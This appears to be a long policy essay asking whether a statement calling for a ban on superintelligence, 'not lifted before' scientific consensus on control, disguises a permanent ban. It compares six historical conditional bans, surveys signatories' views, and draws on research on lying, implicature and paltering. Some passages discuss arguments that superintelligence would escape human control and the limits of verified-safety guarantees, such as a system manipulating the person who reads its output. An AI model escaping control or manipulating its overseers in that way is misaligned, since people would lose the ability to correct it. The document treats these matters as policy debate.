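Opponents of fracking complained that the moratorium was too easy to lift and wanted a full and permanent ban, according to Drill or Drop (2019), a news site on onshore drilling. They pointed out that the government had lifted an earlier moratorium in 2012 after a year, and they questioned what would count as compelling evidence. Some people suspected an electoral tactic, since an election was coming and support for fracking could have cost the governing Conservatives marginal seats.

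Those who doubted the firmness of England's fracking moratorium were right. On 22 September 2022, with gas prices very high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the new prime minister, Liz Truss, lifted it. The same day, her government published a British Geological Survey review, which found that forecasting large tremors was still a scientific challenge. Ministers didn't claim to have the compelling evidence that the moratorium required. They said the country should tolerate more risk to secure its energy, and that companies needed to drill more wells so scientists could collect better data.

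Ball makes the same argument about superintelligence. In England the argument prevailed on fracking for only about five weeks. Truss resigned in October after a chaotic parliamentary vote on fracking, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium with the old condition. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a promise to ban fracking for good, and in October 2025 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, said the government would legislate to do it. A government can therefore lift a conditional ban, or make it openly permanent, without any new finding about safety.

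### Whaling after the scientists had finished

The International Whaling Commission regulates whaling by its member countries. In July 1982 its members voted, by 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, to reduce all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. They promised to keep the decision under review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects and consider other limits. This moratorium, as it is called, has a review date but no condition for lifting it, so no scientific finding would oblige the members to end it.

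Many supporters had argued that nobody knew enough about whale numbers to set safe limits, so the commission's Scientific Committee developed a method for setting them despite limited knowledge. The Revised Management Procedure calculates a catch limit for each whale population from past catches and survey estimates of current numbers. The limit is lower when the estimate is more uncertain, and it is zero for any population below 54% of its original size. The committee tested the method in simulations of a hundred years of whaling, including some in which the data were badly wrong.

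The committee unanimously recommended the procedure, but in 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and the committee's chairman, the biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the members accepted the procedure but refused to use it until they had agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. Talks about that system broke down in 2006, and the moratorium is still in force.

Some of the delay was for practical reasons, because whalers had cheated on a large scale and even a good formula would be worthless if they did so again. But several members, including Australia, had come to oppose commercial whaling however many whales there were. In 2018 a majority declared that commercial whaling was no longer necessary and voted down a Japanese proposal to resume it by 41 to 27. Whaling countries had complained for years that members who would never accept any catch were using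 science as an excuse. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway had formally objected to the ban in 1982, so it was never bound by it, and it has hunted commercially since 1993.

The voting rule also keeps the whaling moratorium in place. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes, so in a vote of 68 countries, 18 could keep the limit at zero. The 1982 vote to adopt the ban needed the same majority, as would have a yearly vote to continue it.

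### Heritable genome editing and "broad societal consensus"

The closest match to the Statement's wording comes from genetics. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass on the change. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create children this way until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was also "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". David Baltimore, who chaired the organizing committee, had been a member of Berg's group in 1974.

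This was advice from scientists, not law, although many countries prohibit the practice. The organizers didn't say who would decide when there was a consensus, or whether it had to be worldwide or only within one country. They recommended revisiting the question regularly.

In February 2017, fourteen months after the 2015 summit, an influential committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. It wanted the public to take part in continuing discussion but did not require consensus. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who had helped organize the summit, defended the requirement in an article that year. The disagreement was about the public's role, because the public can stop a treatment that experts consider safe if consensus is required, but not if experts only have to consult people.

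In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Almost everyone condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The organizers of a second summit, held that week, called his work irresponsible. But they also wanted scientists to define a path toward acceptable trials, and their conditions included attention to societal effects instead of consensus.

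In *Nature* in March 2019, Baylis, Berg and sixteen others called for a moratorium of perhaps five years, during which no country would allow any clinical use of heritable editing. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, showed that the use was justified and established that there was broad societal consensus within that country. This kept the consensus condition but made it easier to satisfy, because a country could go ahead without persuading others. The organizers of a third summit, in 2023, still considered heritable editing unacceptable "at this time".

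Nobody has met either of the 2015 conditions, so it is unclear whether the consensus requirement would remain in place once the technique was safe. But the case shows that experts may start to rewrite such a requirement within two years, well before the technical problem is solved.

### Which conditions went with which endings

| Ban | What would end it | Who decides | Was the condition met? | What happened | Did critics call it a disguised permanent ban? |
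|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate containment | The scientists in the field | Yes, for most experiments | Scientists replaced it with safety rules in 1975 | Not prominently |
| California nuclear plants, 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved method of waste disposal | Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | No | Still in force; the state is studying new reactors | They simply call it a ban |
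| Wisconsin sulfide mines, 1998 | Ten clean years at an operating mine and at a closed one | State regulator and a judge | Never officially | Legislators repealed it in 2017 | Yes |
| Fracking in England, 2019 | "Compelling new evidence" of safety | A government minister | No | Ministers lifted it and restored it in 2022; they now plan a permanent ban | No; opponents thought it too temporary |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | No set condition, only a review by 1990 | Three-quarters of member countries voting | Scientists produced a method for safe limits | Still in force | Whaling countries made a similar complaint |
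| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Safety, and "broad societal consensus" | Nobody named | No | Still widely observed; experts dispute the wording | The dispute was over whether to require consensus |

The recombinant DNA pause had advantages that the others lacked. Its sponsors wanted to resume the work, had called for a meeting to decide on it, and accepted precautions in place of proof of safety. They could also allow most experiments while holding back a few.

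Governments lifted other bans without the condition being met. In Wisconsin, New Jersey and England, the condition was a technical finding that still had not been made after years of waiting (almost three in England). Meanwhile, the disadvantages of waiting grew, or a party that had always disliked the ban came to power. An ordinary majority or a single minister could then end it. Politicians tended to say that circumstances had changed, and they were often right, but the change was in jobs, gas prices or the demand for electricity. Wisconsin's law had a precise condition and England's policy had a vague one, but both were lifted.

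Of the six bans, only the one on whaling stayed in place after scientists had largely finished the task they had been given. By then many member countries objected to killing whales for reasons that no catch limit could address, and the voting rule let a minority keep the ban. Either of these might have been enough to preserve it. DebateUS predicts the same outcome for a superintelligence ban.

Like the 2015 summit's declaration, the Statement asks for broad agreement but doesn't say who would decide whether it exists. Its public buy-in condition leaves room for objections like those to whaling. If Congress turned the Statement into an ordinary statute, Wisconsin and New Jersey would be better precedents. A treaty could end up more like the whaling moratorium, depending on how hard it was to amend.

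### What the cases cannot show about superintelligence

These six cases show that each kind of ending happens, but not how often, because they were chosen for being controversial. When a conditional ban ends as planned, people soon stop talking about it. The European Union banned exports of British beef in 1996 because of mad cow disease and lifted the last of the ban in 2006, after the disease had declined far enough. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed in 2017 once it had a new system for reviewing them. Adding these two would raise the share of bans that ended as designed from one in six to three in eight.

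The causes are also hard to separate. The nuclear bans that ended after 2016 differed in their wording, but their states faced the same rise in demand for electricity. With so few examples, anyone looking for a feature shared by the bans that ended will probably find one.

None of the six bans had a condition that was impossible to meet. Engineers can bury nuclear waste, and some mine may well have run cleanly for ten years. These cases are therefore evidence of what people do when a condition goes unmet for a long time. They are relevant even if a superintelligence ban's condition is impossible to meet, because for decades it would look the same to lawmakers as a difficult one. But if scientists came to agree that nobody could control a superintelligence, lawmakers would be in a position that none of these governments has faced.

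The evidence for lifting a worldwide ban on superintelligence would also be harder to get, because no country would be building it for others to observe. By contrast, Wisconsin could look at mines in California and Canada, and England could look at fracking in the United States and Argentina, even if the geology was different. California was waiting for a federal decision, and Berg's colleagues could continue with less dangerous experiments.

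Mistakes would also be harder to undo with superintelligence. Truss lifted the fracking moratorium before her own party's standard had been met, but Sunak reinstated it before any company had resumed fracking. Wisconsin Democrats can keep reintroducing their bill. But if the uncontrollability arguments are right, a government that allowed one superintelligence could not restore the ban afterward.

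Violations would matter more under a superintelligence ban than under these earlier bans, because it would have to hold in every country able to build superintelligence. Norway and Japan hunt whales without ending the moratorium for everyone else, and He Jiankui's experiment, which produced gene-edited babies, if anything strengthened opposition to the practice.

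## What the ban's advocates believe and have said

Jon Erpenbach denied that Wisconsin's mining law was a ban, but said companies could not meet its condition. Supporters of the Statement may be doing something similar, depending on whether they expect its consensus condition to be met. Some are trying to meet the condition themselves. Others would oppose superintelligence even if scientists met the condition. The current head of the institute behind the Statement has argued that people could not control a superintelligence.

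For many of the well-known signatories, the main evidence of their views is a short comment in Hardin's press release for the launch. The institute chose which comments to print, so the comments show that some signatories hold a view, but not how common it is among all 71,390 signatories.

### Signatories who want scientists to meet the condition

Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, called it a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" and said it was not a ban "in the usual sense". The word "adequate" fits the risk-based reading of the consensus condition. If Russell's description is right, a company that took those measures could develop superintelligence.

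Yoshua Bengio goes further and wants scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even if a user wants them to. This is a strict standard, which even a kitchen knife doesn't meet. But he presents this work as the way to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to think people might build superintelligence once they know enough.

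Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, said that nobody should unleash such a technology until its developers and funders know that it "cannot escape human control". This standard is strict, but he leaves the judgment to the people who would gain most from deciding that it has been met. "Unleash" could also mean release rather than build, in which case Wolfsthal would allow some development that the Statement prohibits.

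In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, explains why he signed. He recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says scientists cannot offer the same reassurance about superintelligence, because they see no technical means of controlling it. The comparison suggests that a good enough calculation would matter to him, even if it fell short of proof.

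Other signatories also tie their objection to present conditions. Mowshowitz put "for now" in the headline of his article about the Statement. He quotes Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, who thinks it would be insane to develop superintelligence under intense competition and with "anything like our current level of understanding".

Some of these people have also worked on the problem. In 2024, the year before the Statement, Russell, Bengio and Tegmark were among the many co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes how developers might give a quantitative guarantee about an AI system. They would need three things:

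- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, as long as the world model is accurate.

The guarantee doesn't cover any way of doing harm that the world model leaves out, such as manipulating the person who reads the output. Even so, researchers who thought the consensus condition was impossible to meet would have little reason to design a method for meeting it. In 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had titled a paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, which implies that there is a path, though only one.

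People often work on problems they expect to fail at, so this research is better evidence of hope than of confidence. Tegmark has little trust in the alternative, recursive scalable oversight, which he estimates would usually fail. He could consistently think that control is possible but that nobody will achieve it for a very long time.

### Signatories who object to superintelligence itself

The actor Stephen Fry said at the launch that superintelligence would "by definition" be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If he meant this literally, then on his view the consensus condition is logically impossible to meet, and the Statement is a de facto permanent ban. But the Statement's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention control, so Fry's conclusion needs a further argument, such as Yampolskiy's claim that people cannot regulate what they cannot model.

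Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines unacceptably dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Safety research could address the danger, but it could not make superintelligence necessary. Moore didn't explain why he thinks creating it is immoral. Making it safe would resolve his moral objection if he objects to gambling with other people's lives, but not if he believes people should not create minds greater than their own.

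The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and said it would "likely" break the operating system of human civilization. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said that pursuing it threatened the foundations of "our common humanity".

None of the four said how long the ban should last. Their objections concern the public buy-in condition more than the consensus condition, because a citizen who thinks superintelligence is immoral or pointless can refuse to support it whatever scientists say. They can also accept the Statement in full, because it doesn't commit anyone to lifting the ban. Someone who shares their views might expect the ban to be permanent without an opinion on whether superintelligence can be controlled.

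Moore and Harari both want AI tools that help people with practical problems, and Moore mentions curing diseases. Bostrom's estimate of what people would lose under a permanent ban assumes that the cure for aging would come from superintelligence. If weaker tools could provide it, people would lose far less, and the ban's supporters would have less reason to care whether the consensus condition could be met.

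### Yampolskiy and Aguirre

Roman Yampolskiy has the strongest reason to expect that the ban would never end by its own terms. The launch release doesn't name him as a signatory, though he could easily be among the tens of thousands who signed later. When his book on uncontrollability came out in 2024, the publisher wrote in its announcement that he thinks nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. That is a conditional ban on the strict reading, and he argues that the required proof cannot exist. He has published both views, so readers of his work can infer that such a ban would be permanent.

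His name has also appeared in the campaign for Sanders and Casar's bill. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition that a member of the public wrote on a service for contacting Congress, credits him with arguing that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries only experts can interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The attribution is secondhand, and both arguments support banning superintelligence early without addressing how long the ban should last.

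Anthony Aguirre's expectations matter more to the charge, because he speaks for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement. He was its executive director at the launch, when Tegmark was its president, and has since become president and chief executive. Seven months before the launch, Aguirre wrote in the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human* that the kind of superhuman AI companies were pursuing was "inherently uncontrollable". *Control Inversion* then made the case at length. In the summer of 2026 he made it again in a video, which the institute's newsletter promoted as explaining why aligning AI with human values isn't enough to keep humanity in charge.

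In early September 2026, Aguirre proposed a rule that sounds more hopeful, quoted in Marcus's *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). It would let companies continue to develop narrow tools and systems significantly below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could develop systems with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy "only if and when" they had demonstrated, "with high assurance to a capable independent authority", that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

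Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, recommended this wording to Sanders and Casar. He opposed their bill because it was permanent and, in his view, unilateral, although it directs the United States to seek international agreements. He preferred Aguirre's rule because a high bar gives companies an incentive to meet it, but that holds only if they have some chance of succeeding.

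Aguirre's proposed rule is consistent with his paper *Control Inversion*, though the two may seem to conflict. "Only if and when" sets a requirement and implies nothing about whether anyone will meet it. The rule would leave room for the formally verified systems that he thinks might be controllable in theory.

The rule would also apply to systems only slightly more capable than today's, which Aguirre might well expect developers to keep under control. A company could pass the test for one of those systems within a few years. On his account, a company would fail the test for a superintelligence on the current path and might fail it on any other. The rule could therefore be an ordinary licensing rule for most of the systems it covers and a de facto permanent ban on the most powerful.

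Aguirre has not been consistent about the standard of evidence. "High assurance" and "sufficient" control suggest the risk-based reading. Three weeks later, in *Statement*, a response to speeches at the UN General Assembly, Aguirre (2026) called for licenses that force companies to "guarantee" that systems are controllable and safe, before both development and release. If he means "guarantee" literally, his demand is closer to the strict reading, and Yampolskiy would say that no company could ever meet it. Aguirre also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, but he gave no condition for ending the halt.

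The best evidence that he doesn't regard the ban as permanent is at the end of the same *Executive summary*, where he writes that people "may eventually choose" to develop more powerful systems once they have the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely. He wants humanity as a whole to make that choice deliberately, since it would be irreversible. *Keep the Future Human* describes the policy as closing the gates to superintelligence, a metaphor that allows for opening them again.

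But the systems Aguirre imagines building at that point are "more sovereign" and less like tools, and he hopes they would act as wise and powerful benefactors. Such a system might be safe, but people would not control it, so it would fail the consensus condition. People would have to amend the condition or set it aside to build one. Aguirre apparently expects a very long ban that might one day end, though perhaps not in the way the Statement describes.

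### How long campaigners want a ban to last

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has a reputation as the most pessimistic organization in the field, but it does not describe the ban it wants as permanent. MIRI researchers drafted a treaty that would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades", and they want to delay development until people can do it safely. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if somebody develops smarter-than-human AI "this decade". That forecast is about the present state of knowledge and leaves open what might happen after fifty years of research.

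MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, argued at Yale in April 2026 that governments should ban superintelligence. He spoke alone because travel delays kept his opponent, Dean Ball, away. Pierre reports in *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned* that Bourgon said superintelligent systems might be to people as people are to mice or ants, and that there was little hope at present of knowing how to control them. Asked how likely superintelligence was to cause extinction, he said his estimate moved between 25% and 75%. The low end of that range implies he was not sure both that control was impossible and that losing control would be fatal. He also talked about how many problems people could solve "if we got it right".

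Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, is less clear about how the ban would end. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues for a prohibition because there is "no technical solution in sight" that would keep humans in control. This suggests that a solution would change the case for a ban, but he gives no end date or condition for lifting it. He also does not think a solution would be enough, because even if one scientist found a method of control, another company or country could still build a superintelligence without it. Governments would then need at least a permanent rule against building superintelligence unsafely, even if they allowed the safe method.

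Miotti models his proposal on nuclear nonproliferation, whose main treaty has no lifting condition. He also warns that better algorithms and chips might, within a few years, make superintelligence so cheap to build that nobody could monitor compliance. He offers this as a reason to act soon, whereas Bostrom treats it as a way for a ban to fail.

The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI want different things. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, asks governments to pause the most powerful AI until people know how to build it safely and keep it under democratic control. Those conditions resemble the two in the Statement. Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group that has blockaded OpenAI's offices, openly campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

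In a post that Axios quotes, Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and "a permanent BAN on superintelligence". He described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate "beyond our control". By that description, his permanent ban would not cover a superintelligence that people could control, so it would allow some of what the Statement would permit after a consensus. The bill itself seems broader. His Senate office says that it would ban systems that surpass human intelligence, without limiting this to uncontrollable ones, and that a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built.

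Daniel Kokotajlo also signed the Statement, but he wants a much shorter delay than Fry, who apparently thinks the time for superintelligence will never come. Kokotajlo co-wrote the AI Futures Project's proposal to postpone superintelligence until 2040. Axios reports that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Kokotajlo told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises.

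### Why the Statement has conditions at all

Dean Ball was arguing about vagueness when he said he would have kept silent about a text saying "we shouldn't do this ever." The blogger Scott Alexander had defended the Statement as a declaration of values that could come before any detailed plan. Ball granted that an analogy to the abolition of slavery made some sense, but he objected to "until proven safe" because he didn't understand how existing research could proceed under it.

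This preference seems strange at first, since a permanent ban would stop at least as much research. Ball may have thought that "never" expresses a moral position, whereas "until" requires an official body with the power to decide when the ban can end, and he feared such a body. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball was wrong about himself and would have objected to either version, though in different words.

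Kokotajlo's reply comes closest to explaining the clause. He wrote that he imagined the drafters had meant it as a "conciliatory/compromise/nuance clause" to make the text more appealing to people like Ball, and added, "I guess they were wrong." But he was guessing at their motives, since he signed the Statement but did not draft it. He said he signed because it seemed to be basically common sense. Mowshowitz, another signatory, agreed that most people would take the clause as conciliatory. Their comments are better evidence of how readers take the clause than of why the drafters wrote it.

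In the launch's context paragraph and Hardin's press release, the Future of Life Institute gives no reason for including conditions. The context paragraph says the institute wants to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Tegmark has explained why the conditions are vague, which is a different question. In his exchange with Ball, he pointed out that people had rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice.

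The bans on slavery and child labor are awkward comparisons for a conditional ban, because nobody expects them to end once experts agree that the practice is safe. The people who made these comparisons were defending a call for action that lacked details, and may not have been thinking about how long the ban would last. In his debate with Ball the following month, Tegmark instead compared the ban to drug approval and reactor licensing, which let companies go ahead once they meet the conditions.

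The conditions may have had more to do with supporters than with opponents. Bengio and Mowshowitz, who don't rule out superintelligence for good, would have found it hard to sign a text that said "never". Moore might have found a text that asked only for adequate safety measures too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI would have written a different statement, but he signed because he didn't want small differences to get in the way. The wording "not lifted before" allowed all of them to sign without agreeing on what would happen once the conditions were met.

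The consensus condition also resembles a question in the institute's own poll. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans wanted to wait for "scientific agreement", not just for safety. The institute released the poll with the Statement, so it may have chosen the condition's wording partly because it knew that most people would accept it. That would not show that the drafters thought the condition was impossible to meet, since they could have added it to win support and also meant it.

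The Future of Life Institute's publicity often leaves out the conditions, though one might expect it to mention them whenever it could if it had wanted to disguise a permanent ban. In the launch release, Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it", a few paragraphs above Russell's remark that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense. The headline of the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also omits the conditions. When Miotti cites the Statement, he writes only that its signatories called for a prohibition. Browne includes both conditions when he explains what he signed, but in the same passage he calls for preventing superintelligence "outright".

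## Judging whether the conditional wording is honest

An advocate who expects the ban to last forever can repeat the Statement word for word without lying. On the most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying means telling someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The Statement calls for a prohibition. A call is not a claim about the world, so nobody can lie simply by making one. If the Statement's wording is dishonest, it must be because of what it leads readers to believe.

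The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a couple, John and Mary. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. By the usual definition, Mary has misled John without lying to him. A few philosophers would call her answer a lie because what she conveyed was false. Either way, she was trying to deceive him, so advocates who show that they haven't lied haven't yet shown that they have been honest.

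### Why "not before" suggests that something could happen

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Paul Grice explained how people convey things they do not state, which he called implicatures. In one example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that "he likes his colleagues, and he hasn't been to prison yet". The listener will wonder why the speaker mentioned prison, and may conclude that the speaker thinks the friend is likely to steal, though he never said so.

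Implicatures arise because people expect conversation to be cooperative. Listeners assume that a speaker will give as much information as they need and no more, will say only what she believes and has evidence for, and will be relevant, clear and brief. If she seems to break one of these rules, they look for something she might believe that would make her wording sensible.

Suppose a father who lives in an apartment tells his daughter, "We won't get a dog before we have a yard." She could reason as follows.

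1. He has ruled out a dog for as long as we have no yard, which could be forever.
2. If he thought we would never have a yard, he could have said "We're never getting a dog." That would have been shorter and would have told me more.
3. He knows this, and he mentioned the yard anyway.
4. So he must think we might have a yard one day.

A reader of the Statement can reason in the same way. If its supporters thought scientists could never agree that superintelligence was controllable, they could have asked for an unconditional ban. They added a condition, so they must think it might be met. But the wording doesn't suggest that control is likely, just as the daughter can't conclude that the family will have a yard soon, or even that it probably ever will.

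The daughter will probably also conclude that her father will agree to a dog once they have a yard. He hasn't promised this, but if he meant to refuse anyway, he had no reason to mention the yard. Similarly, "not lifted before" sets only minimum conditions for ending the ban, yet readers will naturally think that its supporters would let it end once both conditions were met.

The father can withdraw the first suggestion without contradicting himself by saying, "We won't get a dog before we have a yard, and I doubt we ever will." Most implicatures allow this, according to *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, a study of how American voters interpret statements by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Its example is "Mary ate some of the cookies", which normally conveys that she left some, although the speaker can add that she ate them all. An advocate can similarly ask for a ban "not lifted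 before scientists agree that superintelligence is controllable, which I doubt will ever happen". This adds only six words, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving it out of a speech or an article.

Listeners' background knowledge can also remove the suggestion that the ban could end. People understand "not until hell freezes over" to mean never because they know the condition is a joke. If the public were equally sure that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would read the Statement as a call for a permanent ban. But a reader with no opinion about whether a superintelligence can be controlled will take the condition at face value.

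Paraphrases of the Statement often replace "not before" with "until", as Dean Ball did when he objected to "until proven safe". The two can differ in meaning in sentences about the past. "She didn't leave until midnight" means that she did leave, while "she didn't leave before midnight" is true even if she is still there. This difference mostly disappears in a rule about the future. A detective who announces that nobody leaves until the thief confesses can mean it even if he suspects that the thief never will. Either wording therefore allows a ban that never ends, though "until" probably makes an end sound more likely.

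Readers can draw these conclusions from a political text even if they don't expect campaigners to be cooperative. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* notes that implicatures arise even when a lawyer questions a hostile witness in court. Suspicion is more likely to make readers look for another explanation of the wording than to stop them drawing conclusions from it. They might guess, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, that the drafters added the condition to please their opponents, in which case it would be weak evidence of what the drafters expect.

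### Misleading, lying and hedging

Marsili and Löhr, in *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction*, begin with a standard case. A dying woman asks her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but has since learned that he died. Answering "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true but give her the same false belief.

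Many people think a true but misleading answer is better than a lie. Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that it is not, other things being equal. She thinks that, except in some very special contexts, a person who feels a need to deceive "might as well just go ahead and lie". One defense of misleading is that the listener shares the blame because she drew the false conclusion herself. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, disagrees with Saul about whether misleading is better than lying, but like her he rejects this defense. Listeners have to assume that speakers are cooperating, so they can't just choose not to draw the conclusion. And a victim's part in bringing about a harm doesn't generally excuse the person who caused it. For example, a burglar is no less guilty because the owner left a window open.

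Webber thinks lying is worse than misleading because it does more damage to trust. People who catch a speaker lying can no longer rely on what she states, and so can't rely on what she suggests either. If they catch her misleading them, they only need to distrust what she suggests, and can still get the truth by asking her directly. His example is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former home secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Viewers could see that Howard never gave a straight answer, but Webber argues that his refusal to lie may have given them more reason to believe what he did state.

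An advocate for the ban can face the same kind of question: "Do you think anyone will ever be able to control a superintelligence?" If she has been misleading people but is unwilling to lie, she must either tell the truth or visibly avoid the question. Misleading has this advantage over lying, but it only helps people who think to ask. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Saul's case with Seana Shiffrin's view that lying is distinctively wrong, then treats dishonesty as a separate notion that needs its own definition. The charge against the Statement concerns dishonesty in this broader sense.

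Speakers can also have a good reason to say less than their listeners would like. Grice points out that his rules can clash, for example when a speaker can't give all the information people want without claiming something she lacks evidence for. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, imagine a traveler who has overheard that a flight is late. If a stranger asks him whether it is, "I think so, but I'm not sure" is a better answer than "yes".

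A consensus condition can be an honest hedge, expressing a doubt the speaker really has. An advocate who doesn't know whether superintelligence can be controlled would claim too much if she said the ban should last forever or named a year when it could end. But an advocate who is concealing her opinion may use the same words to suggest a doubt she doesn't have.

### Experiments on deceiving people with true statements

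In 1998 Bill Clinton told an interviewer that "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. This was true because the relationship had ended months earlier. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues call this paltering in *Artful Paltering* (2017), and define it as the active use of true statements to create a false impression.

In their face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating with a buyer whom the researchers had secretly trained. The students were paid more if they sold at a higher price. The land was worth far more for shops and offices than for housing, and the buyer, who ran a housing company, planned to use it commercially. When the seller asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential property before." After the negotiation, the researchers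 revealed the buyer's plan and asked sellers to rate the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Honesty rating once sellers knew the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true but misleading answer worked almost as well as the lie, and sellers judged it almost as harshly. The difference between the two honesty ratings was not statistically significant, but with fewer than thirty sellers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. An online version with 155 people gave similar results. On a scale where 7 was extremely unethical, participants rated the lie 4.6, the misleading answer 4.3 and the honest answer 3.2.

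Rogers and colleagues also had 98 pairs negotiate online over similar land, and told about half of the buyers to answer with a statement that was true but misleading. Those buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they learned what the buyers had known. An advocate who is sure her wording is fair may therefore misjudge how it will seem to people who later learn what she expected.

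People were also more willing to palter than to lie, even when lying gave them a better chance of a cash bonus. In an experiment with 550 people who imagined selling an unreliable car, 71% of those who could palter chose to mislead the buyer, compared with 55% of those who could lie. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% admitted paltering in at least some of their negotiations and 21% admitted lying. The survey deserves less weight than the experiments because of the apparent role of one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, in collecting its data. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say the survey was the only part of the paper for which she helped collect data, and the fourth doesn't know. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies.

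People judged their own paltering (misleading someone with true statements) more harshly when they had been asked a direct question. In the last experiment, 255 people imagined selling a car with engine trouble and making a true but misleading statement about it. On a scale where 7 was the most ethical, they rated themselves 2.7 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.4 if the buyer had not. Because they were rating themselves, the experiment does not show how buyers would have seen the difference.

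The experiments don't refute Webber, because they measured trust in general, not whether people would still believe the buyer's plain statements. They do suggest that people won't forgive a misleading truth much more readily than a lie once they discover it. But the experiments all involved bargaining over money. Rogers and colleagues suspect that paltering is common in politics but did not test it there. The speakers in the experiments also knew the fact they were hiding, whereas an advocate who thinks control is impossible is withholding a disputed forecast, which her audience might find easier to forgive.

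Organizations can also mislead people without meaning to. Powell and colleagues studied a page on which the American Diabetes Association listed "myths" about diabetes and explained why each was wrong. One supposed myth was that people with diabetes are more likely to get colds and other illnesses. The association first denied this, and only later mentioned that people with diabetes are more likely to have serious complications from flu. People who read the association's explanations did worse on a test of basic facts about diabetes than people who read no explanations.

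The researchers then rewrote the explanations, keeping the main content but removing vague phrases and putting the important points first. Among people who read the myth about colds with its original explanation, 41% knew that diabetes weakens the immune system and makes serious infections more likely, compared with 76% of those who read the rewritten explanation. Powell and colleagues suspect that the association was trying not to stigmatize patients or make their treatment sound too hard. An institute that wants its statement to appeal to as many people as possible could similarly mislead readers without meaning to deceive anyone.

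### Four tests for a speaker

Whether a particular advocate is being honest depends on the answers to four questions.

1. How likely does she think it is that the condition will come about?
2. If it did, would she accept an end to the ban?
3. Has she said what she expects where this audience will see it?
4. Would the audience decide differently if it knew?

The test of credence compares what the speaker believes with what her wording suggests. The wording suggests only that control is possible, so even a credence of 0.2 would support it. At a credence of 0.05, she could still insist that she had said nothing false, but her readers may have quite different expectations about the ban's length. In the duration model, a reader who thinks control is probably possible should expect a much shorter ban than she should.

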